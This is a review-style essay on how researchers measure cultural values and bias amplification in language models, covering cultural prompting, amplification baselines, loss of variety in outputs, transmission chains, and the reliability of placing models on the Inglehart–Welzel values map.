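Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. If a model holds a country's values but doesn't produce them by default, cultural prompting should bring them out. Two studies from December 2025 tested this with a 24-question survey that gives each country scores on six scales, such as individualism and deference to authority. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences between their scores.

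Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, asked eight models to answer for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Overall, the answers from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, moved closer to those countries, while Llama 3.1's moved further away. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance fell by about a quarter, from 1,037 to 792.

In the strangest result, every model that answered as France ended up closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, was 209 points from France and only 60 from the United States. A lack of French text is probably not the reason, since French is one of the largest languages in Common Crawl. Models generally gave democracies low scores for deference to authority and other countries high ones. If they based their answers for France on its political system, those answers would resemble American ones.

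In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared cultural prompting with a change of language. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The table gives the combined distance from China for six GPT and DeepSeek models:

| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,350 |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145 |
| Chinese, answering as China | 1,059 |
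| English, answering as China | 948 |

Both methods helped, but naming China in English worked best. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 came close to China when asked in Chinese without any mention of the country, while DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 stayed closer to the United States in all six combinations of language and country tested.

The predictions above imply that DeepSeek's models lack Chinese values. That is hard to believe of models from a Chinese company, and a few failed prompts can't prove it. Luther and Brown suggest that DeepSeek's training method limits how far its models can shift, and in *The American Ghost in the Machine* they point to biases in the training data, but they tested neither explanation. The result also shows that a model's political leanings can differ from its everyday values, since DeepSeek's models repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan.

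### Training on a handful of personas

If a model already holds a group's values, brief fine-tuning might be enough to make it express them. Czolgowski and Iyasele (September 2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with a survey question that asks people to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. In China, 52% of people answer 1, while in the United States, 39% answer 10. They described 63 kinds of people to each model by country, sex, age and education, and collected 100 answers for each kind. They then measured how far the answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match those of real people.

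Before any extra training, Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, did worst on Chinese people, mostly answering 7 or 8 for them. Qwen wasn't asked directly how religious Chinese people are, so the study can't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to apply it. The second is quite possible, because Meister and colleagues, whom Czolgowski and Iyasele cite, found that models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering as its members.

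The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik 11B, a Polish model, on survey answers from the five groups of Americans it had represented worst. None of these answers were about religion, yet the model's errors on the question about God fell by 16.8% for those groups. This could be a sign that the model already held the right answers.

The effect on other groups suggests otherwise. Errors rose by 50.2% for Chinese people and fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans. The fine-tuning seems to have pushed Bielik's answers upwards for nearly everyone, which reduced errors for religious populations but increased them for non-religious ones. After fine-tuning, the five groups Bielik represented worst were all older Chinese people.

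The same treatment failed on Qwen, where training on Chinese people's answers increased errors for the five Chinese groups by 13.9%. With so few groups, this could be chance. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that preference training had taught Qwen to avoid answers that seem dismissive of religion, but they didn't test this. The study covered only one question and three countries, so it is more useful as a warning about side effects than as a guide to what fine-tuning can achieve.

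### A community's meaning or an outsider's

If a model's answer changes when the prompt names a culture, this shows that the model holds something about that culture, though it may be only what foreigners say about it. Yu and colleagues mention that when GPT-4 was asked what retired men in Azerbaijan do for leisure, it answered chess. This answer is plausible, but it fits a general image of post-Soviet countries better than it describes Azerbaijan.

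The survey experiments contain several answers like this. Models answering as Japan were extremely strict about following company rules and so uninterested in free time that their scores fell below those of real Japanese people. Models answering as India and China expressed so much national pride that their scores moved away from the survey data. Luther and Brown also found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most between countries, but neither was among the three models closest to the real scores. A model that had learned a foreigner's caricature of Japan would give answers much like these.

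The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. For the comparison of China and the United States, Luther and Brown changed questions from "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel", because models were more likely to answer the reworded versions. A model answering these describes other people, and a good description can match the survey closely without resembling anything a Chinese person would say about their own life.

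A deeper problem with cultural prompting is that people who name a culture are mostly explaining it to outsiders, as with biryani recipes. A prompt that asks for a Japanese person's view therefore resembles those explanations more than it resembles a complaint about overtime from someone in Osaka. A model that predicts text well should continue in the explanatory style, even if it has learned from thousands of such complaints.

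The vocabulary in the study of academic writing fits this account. Where the probe's signal was strongest, the Chinese writers' distinctive words included "globalization" and "international", and the British writers' included "considerable" and "uncertainty". Jackson and colleagues also compared the patterns with research on human writers. The British positions had more hedging, as expected from that research, but they also had more emphatic language, which is associated in that research with Chinese-language journals.

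Naming a country also gives little information about any one person in it. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which details such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. A model that gives every Japanese persona the same devotion to work would be wrong about most Japanese people even if it got the average right.

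Researchers could test for outsiders' meanings by writing two versions of each prompt. One would name the country, and the other would be written as a local might write it, mentioning local streets, prices and relatives but not nationality. People from the country could then judge whether each answer sounded like it came from a local or an outsider, without knowing which prompt produced it.

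## Whether models exaggerate what they were trained on

A model that describes Japanese people as stricter about company rules than they are seems to be exaggerating. But if foreigners wrote most of the text it learned from, the exaggeration may be theirs, and the model may have copied it faithfully. Researchers call a pattern amplified if it is stronger in a model's outputs than in a stated baseline:

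amplification = share of outputs with the pattern − share of the baseline with the pattern

### Four baselines

Suppose 85% of a model's answers to "What does a bride wear?" mention a white dress. With invented figures, four possible baselines give very different results:

| Baseline | White dress (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All passages in the corpus about brides' clothes | 60 | 25 |
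| Only the passages that name no country | 80 | 5 |
| Actual weddings around the world | 35 | 50 |
| What women in Jaipur say a bride wears | 10 | 75 |

The first row includes passages about "a Hindu bride" or "a wedding in Chengdu", which rarely mention white. The prompt names no country, so it is more like the passages in the second row, and compared with those, the model has exaggerated very little.

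The second baseline is the best guide to whether the model distorted what it learned. The first shows whether the model's answers give readers a more uniform picture than the corpus does. The last two combine any distortion by the model with the gaps and biases of the people who wrote the text. A developer who wants to fix an answer needs to know whether the problem came from the model or the text, though a user in Jaipur may not care.

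### Cooks and engineers

The usual measure of amplification comes from research on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a program to label who is doing what in a picture. They defined the bias of an activity o towards a gender g as a share of the counts c:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but the program labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of new ones. The share of women rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 points. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points, and it was higher for activities with a very unequal split between men and women in the training set.

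A labelling program must give one answer per picture. If the cook's face is unclear, and two thirds of the cooks in the training pictures were women, "woman" is the best guess every time. The same thing happens when a language model always picks the most likely token. Zhao and colleagues then forced the labels as a whole to stay close to the training proportions. This removed about 40% of the amplification for activities with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of the exaggeration arose when the program turned its probabilities into labels.

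Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether a model that generates pictures also exaggerates. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce pictures of people in 62 occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with pictures from its public training set. Their score is how far the share of women is from 50% in the generated pictures, minus how far it is from 50% in the training pictures. The average amplification depended on which training pictures they used:

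| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any training picture whose caption names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The first figure is misleading because people write captions differently from prompts. In captions, they tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender was mentioned in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, but only 30% of those for male mechanics. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers overall, in 40% of those whose captions stated a gender, and in 10% of those whose captions didn't. When the prompt stated no gender, the model also drew women 10% of the time, which matches the training pictures with similar captions.

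The last figure understates amplification because many captions specify a gender. Among captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the effect also remained for "portrait photo" prompts, even after both restrictions. Still, most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing dissimilar texts.

The pictures can still be harmful. Someone who asks for engineers sees fewer women than there are among the engineers in the training set, because short prompts leave out the details that produced the exceptions.

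### The same comparison for text

The same problem probably arises with culture in text, because writers tend to name a country when they explain a custom to outsiders. If we compare a chatbot's default answers about weddings with every passage about weddings, we include many passages that are very different from the question the chatbot was asked.

One way round this is to take the prompts from the training data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, using 4,442 groups of open-ended prompts, each based on a real example from the fine-tuning data. It also checks whether a bias was already present in the base model, which can separate what fine-tuning added from what pretraining had already produced. To measure whether the model amplifies a pattern in the corpus, a researcher would also have to count how often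 that pattern occurs in matching pretraining passages.

Another approach is to change the corpus and see whether the bias changes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares models trained on different open corpora, using two tests of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative. A score of 50% means no preference. On the first test, models trained on seven corpora, including C4, Dolma and a version of FineWeb, scored between 56% and 59%, with a margin of error of more than 2 points either way. On the second, they scored between 59% and 62%. Leaving Reddit out of Dolma made almost no difference. The corpora may contain stereotypes in similar proportions, which is plausible because most draw on Common Crawl, or the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between them. A score of 58% isn't evidence of amplification without a comparable figure for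 the corpus.

Other researchers compare a model's output with the real world. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write stories about invented people from profiles that included their occupation and education. When the profile didn't state a gender, the model chose women more often than their share of the American workforce would predict, except in heavily male occupations. The model may have learned this bias from the corpus or acquired it later, and a comparison with the workforce can't show which.

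It also matters whether a model shifts the gender balance of every occupation in the same direction or makes each occupation more lopsided. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) draws this distinction in an audit of 41 occupations. Suppose the share of women rises from 80% to 90% among a model's nurses and from 20% to 30% among its carpenters. The nurses are now 10 points further from an even split and the carpenters 10 points closer, so the average amplification is zero even though both shares have changed. An average could also hide a cultural shift, such as a model making every country's answers somewhat more American.

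### Do models vary less than people?

A model can also exaggerate by giving the most common answer too often and rarer ones hardly at all. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and measured how similar the answers were, using the cosine between vectors representing whole texts. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

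Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and a format. This makes answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8. For a better one, they compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs in the original study, under a setting meant to increase variety. So models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

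Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models choose the river more often than people do.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' answers with people's. The researchers asked 3,200 Americans from 16 identity groups questions such as what it is like to be a woman, or a person with impaired vision, in American society. In July and August 2023, they had four models answer as members of the same groups, with 100 answers per group. The models' answers varied less than the people's on nearly every measure. The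 researchers sorted the answers into five positions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of them.

For example, the models often described being non-binary as a struggle with people who ignore one's pronouns. The human answers were more complicated. One participant wrote about misconceptions over pronouns and over who "qualifies" as non-binary, and another used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote gibberish, yet it still varied less than people on every measure except the one that counts unusual words. The flattening also appeared in Wizard Vicuna, whose makers had removed moralising answers from its fine-tuning data, so cautious fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

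These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Post-training also doesn't always reduce variety. Gadhia found that it made OLMo 3's stories about men more varied when the profile stated their gender. Stories about women showed a smaller increase after supervised fine-tuning, and the increase was no longer significant after the later stages.

Whether models seem to exaggerate also depends on the human baseline. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* asked for descriptions of 240 social groups and found much more diverse views in the language models than in Baidu's search suggestions, which are based on what people type. Search suggestions show the most popular queries, so it is easy for a model to be more diverse, but they are a relevant baseline for someone who would otherwise have used a search engine.

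### Low variety and a shifted average

A loss of variety and a shifted average are separate findings. If people in a town rate how much say parents should have in a wedding, from 1 to 7, and give the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, their average is 3. A model that always answers 3 has the right average but no variety, so it hides the town's disagreements. Another model, which gives the answers from 3 to 7 equally often, has the right amount of variety but misstates the town's views, because its average is 5.

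When there are only two possible answers, a shift in the average is harder to separate from a loss of variety. For example, both happen when the share of female cooks rises from 67% to 84%.

The survey comparisons in which models answered for China or France used national averages, so a model could have scored well even if it gave the same answer for every French person. By contrast, the entropy figures for the countries that models name show how evenly a model spreads its choices, but not which countries it favours.

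Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured the variety of models' answers separately from whose views the answers resembled. They asked people outside each group to imitate its members, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models were often closer to the imitations. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. More variety wouldn't correct this, because the answers could differ from one another and still all be outsiders' clichés.

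### Stories that models retell

People summarise, rewrite and forward what models produce, often with the help of another model. Psychologists study such processes with transmission chains, in which each participant retells the previous participant's version of a story.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used this method with ChatGPT in five preregistered experiments. Like people, the model favoured social information, negative information, threats, biologically odd events and details that fit gender stereotypes. They infer that such content is widespread in the training data. That is plausible, but a retelling experiment can't confirm it, since later training could also have affected which details the model keeps.

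Their method counts which parts of the original remain in the retelling. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted additions and found that people invented more than ChatGPT did, and sometimes told the story from another character's point of view. People and models may therefore drop similar details while only people replace them with much new material.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of 50 steps, with six models including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

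end = I + s × start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on the value I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|. In an invented example, difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with I = 8 and s = 0.2, so the attractor is 10 years. A text that requires 20 years of schooling comes out of one chain at 12, and feeding the result into a second chain brings it to 10.4. A text that requires 5 years comes out at 9 and then 9.8.

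Texts converged faster when the models had more freedom. Convergence was strongest when the models were told to continue a text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Toxicity converged most strongly, quickly falling to almost nothing. Changes in other properties depended on the model. For example, texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Small changes at each step can therefore add up, but Perez and colleagues didn't measure cultural content, so we can't conclude that a story about a Yoruba wedding would become more American each time.

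Chains of people also simplify what they pass on. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from an artificial language as people learned it from one another, although each learner had only a weak preference for regularity. In an experiment described in *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, people tried to remember randomly assigned traits of imaginary aliens. After several rounds, the traits had turned into something like stereotypes of aliens with the same shape or colour. To show that models exaggerate more than people do, researchers have to compare model chains with human chains as well as with the original story.

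### When people accept a model's words

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of a cultural effect on people's own writing. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was a request for leave from work. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key.

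GPT-4o's first suggestion for the food was always pizza or sushi, and for the festival it was always Christmas. Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans did, and about half of the text in their essays came from the model. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the requests for leave, which rarely mention anything obviously Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions therefore affected how people wrote as well as which foods and festivals they named.

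Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones to see which group had moved towards the other. Indians moved towards Americans' unassisted style (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) more than Americans moved towards Indians' (0.12). Both effects are small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

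The essays written with suggestions seem to have lost cultural detail. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". These are selected examples from different people, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it was.

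There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences. Three Indians who had suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

Model-written text can also affect how people judge others. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who saw recommendations based on character descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotyped recommendations made people's first impressions more stereotyped, while recommendations that went against the stereotype reversed the bias. The experiments measured amplification against people's own judgements.

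### Will future models learn from this text?

Many researchers expect these effects to compound. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that as the use of models becomes widespread, the texts that models produce spread and become a basis for passing on knowledge. If developers then train new models on those texts, a meaning that one model exaggerated could become even more exaggerated in the next.

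Parts of this argument have support. AI-written pages are a growing share of Common Crawl, and some developers deliberately add machine-written text to their training data. Perez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained each model on the output of the one before. The models sometimes came to produce mostly the most likely outputs, and rare ones disappeared. But developers normally mix new human text with the old, which limits the effect.

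In the earlier example, 60% of the corpus's passages about brides mention white. If every model mentions white 25 percentage points more often than its corpus, a tenth of the next corpus comes from the model, and people keep writing as before, the share rises to 62.5%. After many rounds, it levels off at about 62.8%. The increase would be larger if models wrote more of the corpus. It would also be larger if people began to write like the models, as the Indian participants did to a small extent. In that case, some of the new human-written text about Diwali would already contain the model's description of it.

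A new model will not necessarily pick up a habit just because its corpus contains examples of it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found the vocabulary that chatbots use to deny things about themselves in Dolma, which includes chatbot transcripts, but not in the Pile, an older corpus. Yet the OLMo 2 base model showed no increase in the behaviour over four trillion tokens of training. This result covers one habit in one model, and the version of Dolma searched only approximates OLMo 2's training data. Models might more easily pick up a way of describing weddings that is spread over millions of ordinary pages than a chatbot's remarks about itself.

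Model-written text may already be making exaggeration harder to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three of their prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, and didn't use them as a human baseline.

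## How cultural values and meanings in models are measured, and how reliably

Most claims about the cultural values of language models rely on questions that social scientists wrote for people. Researchers put the questions to a model and check which country's answers are closest to the model's. This method is inexpensive and allows direct comparison with surveys of hundreds of thousands of people. But when people rate the importance of God in their lives, their answers describe something outside the survey. A model has no such life, so researchers have to establish what, if anything, its answers measure.

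### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The best-known measure is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel that positions countries by their values. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

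A country's position depends on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Eight of them ask people how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether greater respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. The other two ask them to choose the most important goals for their country and the most important qualities for children to learn. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the combination of answers on which people differ most (PC1) and a second, unrelated combination (PC2). Each person gets a score on both, which researchers rescale:

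x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position on the map is the average of its people's scores. The two scores account for only 39% of the variation in the answers, so two people at the same point can still disagree on many questions.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) added language models to the map. The final version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). They told each model in English that it was "an average human being", asked it the ten questions, and calculated its position as if it were a survey respondent. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine similar descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

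All five models landed on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the vertical axis they varied, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, telling the models that they were born and lived in a particular country. Some of GPT-4o's distances from the real countries were:

| Country | No country named | Answering as someone from the country |
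|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of 107 countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Cultural prompting brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people in 71% of the countries. Without this prompting, its answers almost exactly matched Finland's, but they moved away when the model was told to answer as a Finnish person. The original match therefore can't have reflected much knowledge of Finland and may have been a coincidence. OpenAI has since replaced all five models, but newer models gave similarly uneven results in the prompting studies of December 2025.

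### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise between May and July 2026 with twelve models, to find out how much a position depends on chance and wording. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and nine small open-weight models. For each question they calculated three standard deviations:

- σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws).
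- σ_prompt is the spread of its answers across 30 wordings. These combine ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones: neutral, friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and combative ("Be direct and give your candid response").
- σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of the different models.

They combined these into a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

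| Model and question | σ_seed | σ_prompt | σ_culture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B on the importance of God | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B on homosexuality | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2.16 | 0.45 |

If the ratio is above 1, a single answer is too noisy to distinguish the model from the group's average. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had one. The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic model AceGPT 7B on abortion.

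The ratio is deliberately strict. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians would normally combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower Gemma's ratio from 1.65 to 1.17. An average over many wordings also varies much less than a single answer. Nguyen and Ahmad left GPT-4o at its default temperature when they varied the wording, so its σ_prompt probably includes some random variation that was already part of σ_seed.

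Averaging doesn't help, however, if every wording shares the same tone. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from Taiwan in the earlier study. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.11. Some of the positions in the neutral tone, with the number of questions on which each model's ratio exceeded 1, were:

| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular values (y) | Ratio above 1 |
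|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |

Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. The friendly and combative tones moved the average model further in that direction. These results support the broad finding that the models lean towards self-expression when people ask them survey questions in English. But a single set of answers is not nearly precise enough to show that a certain model is closest to Finland, or more Dutch than Swedish.

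### What the ratio leaves out

The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio shows whether we can tell one model from another but doesn't capture a bias they all share. Suppose all twelve models had rated homosexuality 10, "always justifiable", in every run, while the average in some country was 2. The spread between models would be zero and no ratio could be calculated, even though every model differed from that country's average by 8 points. To find out whether models as a group differ from Jordanians, we would have to compare the gap between the models and Jordanians with the noise.

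The signal also depends on which models are in the group. Adding one model with bizarre answers would increase σ_culture and so lower every other model's ratio, without making their answers any steadier.

A model can also have a low ratio when its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on homosexuality, but 25 of the other 29 wordings produced a different answer from the first. The ratio was low because answers varied even more between models. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their test concerns reliability (whether a measurement is consistent), not validity (whether it measures culture at all). GPT-4o mini was among the steadiest models and also had the most extreme score for self-expression.

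### When the format changes the answer

Changing the layout of a survey can shift a model's answers by more than people's answers vary between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked the models for the text of an option instead of its number. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

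The researchers found the same problem in a more realistic task, in which models compared job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two ways, for instance to sound more individualist or more collectivist. When the models had to explain their reasoning before rating the letters, their preferences changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.94 times with a software-optimised prompt. The researchers conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a nation's views than a model is. That overstates the failure if, as seems likely, the human figures are national averages. Averages over many people lie close together, and a real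 Japanese respondent, who must choose one answer per question, would also be some distance from the Japanese average.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. They also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries.

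They see this as evidence that the forced choice created the preference. It may have, but developers also train chatbots to express neutrality on such questions, and GPT-4 paired girls with the arts despite its excellent results on direct tests of bias. A forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a ranking of nations, and a neutral option can let a model avoid showing a leaning that would affect its decisions, so researchers who use only one format can't tell which has happened.

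### Does the corpus explain the tilt?

Tao and colleagues listed three possible causes of the tilt: English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of American developers. A study by Kazemi and colleagues gives some support to the second. They told models to answer as citizens of particular countries, across 21 country-language pairs. The share of websites in the language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rate and 72% in GPT-4 Turbo's. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

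The way they counted errors makes these figures less reliable. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is therefore an error if the average is 2, but an answer of 5 is not an error if the average is 8. They also left out Mandarin, on which the models did unusually badly. In their data, Mandarin has the same share of websites as Indonesian, so including it would probably have weakened the correlation.

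The correlation could also arise if the models gave slightly adjusted Western answers for every country. They would then make their largest errors for countries whose people hold values far from Western ones, whatever they had learned from text in Hausa or Tajik. Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan are such countries, and the models made some of their largest errors for them.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue against the corpus explanation. They reason that if training text determined a model's position, a model trained for Arabic speakers should move towards Arab countries. AceGPT, which is such a model, couldn't be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. The three Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba trained on a lot of Chinese text, were all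 on the self-expression side.

These results could still fit the corpus explanation if the models also learned from a lot of English. AceGPT did. Its developers started from Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and then added Arabic, so the corpus explanation never predicted a thoroughly Arab model. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this for Qwen, because its training text is secret. The researchers also asked both models every question in English, which is likely to bring out whatever a model learned from English speakers.

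The results on the vertical axis also fit the corpus explanation better than those on the horizontal axis. The two smaller Qwen models scored 3.77 and 3.96 for secular values, well above any Western model, and China is a secular country in these surveys. But the largest Qwen model scored −0.60, so the fit may be due to chance.

A short workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), does report a difference between Western models, which put "Autonomy" first, and Chinese models, which favoured "Harmony". This doesn't contradict the map, since two groups of models can both be on the self-expression side and still rank particular values differently. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining followed by human feedback, but comparing finished models can't separate their effects.

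The effect of language is also less regular than the corpus explanation suggests. If models learn collectivist values from text in, say, Korean, asking in Korean should make any model more collectivist. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models, stating the country each time and changing only the language. In the local language, Claude's answers became slightly less individualist, while Gemini's became more individualist by about the same amount. Stating the country had a large effect on all three models. Claude and Gemini may differ because their companies used different text or different later training, but the experiment can't show which.

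The corpus explanation remains plausible but unproven for everyday values. The evidence for it is much stronger on Chinese politics, where the models' answers changed when researchers altered the training text.

### Forced choices and refusals

In most of these tests a model picks an option, but users mostly read paragraphs that a model writes. In the mythology experiment, models often recognised a god's name in a list but could not produce it themselves. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports a similar gap for eight models, which did well on multiple-choice questions about Igbo life in Nigeria but worse when they had to write short answers, scored by people and a model judge. Even the multiple-choice scores depended on the language. One model, AfriqueQwen 14B, fell by about 25 points from 99.5% when the language changed.

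Refusals cause a different problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, two of the questions that best separate countries on the map. Dropping the unanswered questions discards some of the most informative ones, while counting repeated refusals as the same answer makes the model appear perfectly consistent.

Refusals can also depend on the sampling settings. AceGPT never answered the question about national pride at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it gave a usable answer in five of ten attempts. Llama answered the question about homosexuality in three of ten attempts. A refusal at one setting therefore doesn't mean the model can't answer the question.

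Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make the measurement noisier. AceGPT had refused to answer "How important is God in your life?", so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

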